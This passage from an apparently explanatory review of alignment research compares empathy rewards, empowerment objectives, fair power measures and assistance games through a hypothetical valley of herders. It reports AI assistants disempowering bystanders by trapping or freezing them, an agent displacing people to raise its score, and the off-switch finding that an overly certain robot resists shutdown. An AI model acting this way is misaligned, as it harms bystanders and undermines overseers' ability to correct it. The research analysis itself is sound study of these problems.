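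Managers would also have to decide whether to keep counting people who leave. In the factory world everyone's total is negative, because every step subtracts a point. If the sum covered only those present, removing an agent with a total of −33 would raise it by 33. The paper avoids this by keeping the set of other agents fixed, and the valley's managers would likewise need to keep counting herders who leave.

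This approach requires some knowledge of what other people value. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to do without it by giving the agent a simple version of theory of mind, the ability to reason about someone else's situation. The agent makes up N random reward functions and learns from its own experience how much it could earn under each one. It then estimates how an action a would change those prospects if it were in the other person's position, compared with doing nothing (∅):

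empathy reward = (1/N) × Σ [Qi(s_other, a) − Qi(s_other, ∅)]

Qi is the agent's estimate of its future reward under the i-th random reward function. A separate penalty for side effects uses the same estimates.

The experiments are based on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large vat to save a child who has fallen into it. In one layout, a vat with a person inside blocks the agent's shortest route. An agent with only its task reward smashed the vat as a shortcut, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. Adding the side-effect penalty cut this to 0.3%, because the agent preserved the vat and left the person in it. Adding the empathy reward as well raised the rate to 99.8%. In the simplest layout, when no one was in the vat, the agent with the penalty and both rewards left it intact 99.2% of the time.

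This is good evidence that a penalty for disturbing things can't replace concern for people, but weaker evidence that the agent understands anyone's aims. The agent could learn that vats are bad because it could get stuck in them itself, and the trapped person never moved or wanted anything in particular. Software that administers grazing permits doesn't get hungry or have relatives buried in the valley, so it would learn little about why a herder wants to stay by imagining itself in the herder's place.

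### Keeping options open

Some researchers avoid the question of what people want. Their agents try to preserve or increase people's empowerment, meaning their ability to affect what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure a person's empowerment in state s as

E = I(A; S_H | s)

This is the mutual information between the person's next H actions (A) and the state H steps later. It measures how much one could learn about the later state from those actions. A herder who chooses equally often among four pastures, and always gets the one she chooses, has log2(4) = 2 bits. If the agent fences off three of them, she has 0 bits. She would also have 0 bits if the agent moved her animals among all four on a schedule that ignored her choices. A measure of which pastures remain reachable would miss this second loss.

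An agent can empower people without knowing their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language-model coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the programmer. A similar agent working in a valley might fill in the herders' renewal forms and let them decide where to graze their animals.

But an agent that empowers one person may disempower another. Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if he had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

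This happened in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or built a bottleneck out of boxes. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there. The highest rate came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants that had the same powers but maximized the user's empowerment had the lowest rate. They already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so they gained less by stopping him.

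In the valley, the managers are the agent's users and the herders are bystanders. Flocks that arrive unexpectedly make the managers' plans less reliable, so an agent serving only the managers might close the tracks.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too, and Yang and colleagues tried this by adding it to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. They point out that no set of weights is obviously correct, and that the method gets harder with many bystanders because the assistant must know what each one can do.

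Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include everyone from the start. They define a person's power as

power = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals g the person might have, and C(g) is the probability of attaining each one, discounted for delay. With their suggested ζ of 2, two goals that someone can reach for certain and without delay are worth 1 bit, while four goals with even odds are worth 0. They then combine people's power in a way that favours the weakest:

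total = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

This sum runs over people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power. Then no gain to k others can justify taking one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For one herder to have this protection when 50,000 townspeople would gain, ξ has to be at least 15.6.

Unlike most objectives, this one doesn't tie the herders to a traditional way of life. A herder can put up a metal roof or buy a motorbike without breaking any condition. In Heitzig and Potham's toy model, the robot also sometimes checks before acting. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation (with a discount factor of 0.99). The work is still theoretical, and they plan to test it in a later paper.

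One weakness of the formula is that it counts all possible goals equally, whether or not anyone holds them. Suppose a herder can reliably attain 8 goals in the valley and 64 different ones in a city flat. Moving her to the city raises her power from 3 bits to 6, even if she loses all 8 things she cares about. Officials who want to relocate people to give them better services could make much the same argument. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the agent learns which goals people actually have and gives those more weight.

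The other weakness is that every person with limited power lowers the total. If ξ is 1 and each herder has 2 bits, the total is −8.2 for 1,200 herders and −7.2 for 600. The paper's model has a fixed list of people, so its robot can't gain by shortening the list. But if managers updated the list to include only the valley's current residents, the agent would gain from evictions and from a falling birth rate, as in Russell's carbon dioxide example. Heitzig and Potham expect that very large settings will raise problems with population ethics and with who counts as human, but the valley would have the first problem with only 1,200 people.

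### Whose assistant is it?

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a reward that depends on something only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a standard version and calls the person the "human or principal". Both players try to maximize

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

where a_H and a_R are the person's and the agent's actions at step t, and θ stands for what the person wants. The agent starts with only a range of possibilities for θ. "Restore the valley to its natural state" is then a clue to the objective, and so is a manager's horrified reply to a draft eviction notice.

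For years researchers could solve these games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the game Minecraft. There were more than 10^400 possible designs, and only the builder knew which one was the goal. The assistant predicts the design and the builder's next moves, then searches for useful actions. With its help, a simulated builder had to place or break 179 blocks instead of 245. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

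Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an agent given credit only for its own work may have an incentive to stop a person from acting so that it can do the work itself. A valley agent rewarded for each tree it plants would have a similar reason to keep the herders from planting any.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Over time, their average result approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would achieve. The paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable, so an agent may serve even one cooperative person imperfectly.

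An agent that is uncertain what people want is more willing to accept correction, but it can become less willing as it grows more certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it knows the person is irrational and is too certain what the person wants. An agent that had decided the herders didn't understand their own interests would have a similar reason to ignore their protests.

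The harder problem is who the principal is. The valley's managers don't want the herders gone, so an agent that learned what its managers wanted would leave the herders in place. But suppose a distant ministry gives the orders, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the ministry would like the valley empty. Eviction is worth 60 points if the ministry wants it and −500 if it doesn't. Evicting everyone immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 500 = 4. Asking first loses 1 point, but has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 − 1 = 53. The agent asks, and nine times out of ten the ministry says yes. The agent has been careful, but it has not considered the herders' wishes. The bystander whom Yang and colleagues' assistant kept freezing was in much the same position as the herders.

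Managers could make the residents principals too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that serves several people with different aims and tries to maximize the sum of their rewards. Maximizing the sum can sacrifice the herders' interests, as could the weighted average in CAPTAIN's feedback proposal. The paper also mentions maximizing the reward of whoever is worst off, though its results concern the sum.

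People also have reason to exaggerate what they want. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their wishes to a system, the system must limit itself to two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between such methods. Fickinger and colleagues show that when a system learns what people want from their demonstrations in one common way, a computer can quickly work out which misleading demonstration would benefit a person most.

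Their solution is to learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. In a vote among three people with three options, they calculate that lying could benefit a voter for a third of possible preferences. If a person's own choice also directly affects that person as much as the agent's decision does, the share falls to a ninth. In the valley, this is a good reason to watch where the herders graze instead of relying on a survey, since a herder who used poor pasture just to mislead the agent would end up with thin animals. The method does little about the ministry, which can overstate its wish for an empty valley without losing anything.

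A better arrangement might divide the role of principal. The herders would have the final say on their homes and the pasture they depend on, and the managers would decide on the weir and the tree planting. But an assistance game can't produce that division by itself, because someone has to choose the principals before the agent starts learning.

### Six approaches compared

The table compares these methods with two others: a hard constraint against displacement, and an agreed limit on conditions, such as a maximum percentage of bare soil. An approach resists the removal of residents if the agent has a reason to leave them in place, or no way to displace them, even when displacing them would raise its task score.

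| Approach | What it needs to know about residents | Does it resist removal? | Can residents change how they live? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences read from the state | The traces they leave, and roughly how long they have been there | Weakly, because it protects huts and paths more than their owners | With difficulty, because it favours things as they are | It learns the wishes of whoever last had control of the place |
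| Considerate reward | What each person stands to gain or lose | Yes, if the weight on them is high enough | Yes, if the estimates keep up with their aims | Officials undervalue their losses, or stop counting people who leave |
| Empowerment | What they are able to do | Usually, unless they would have more options elsewhere | Yes | It serves one person at another's expense, or counts options nobody wants |
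| Assistance game | Their choices, if they are principals | Only if a principal objects | Yes, if they are principals | A distant authority is the only principal |
| Hard constraint | Who they are, and what would force them out | Yes, for everything the rule covers | Yes | The agent crowds them, lets services decline or uses a narrow definition of "resident" |
| Agreed limit on conditions | Which conditions they and others will accept | Only while conditions stay within the limit | Yes, within the limit | A drought breaches the limit, or officials tighten it |
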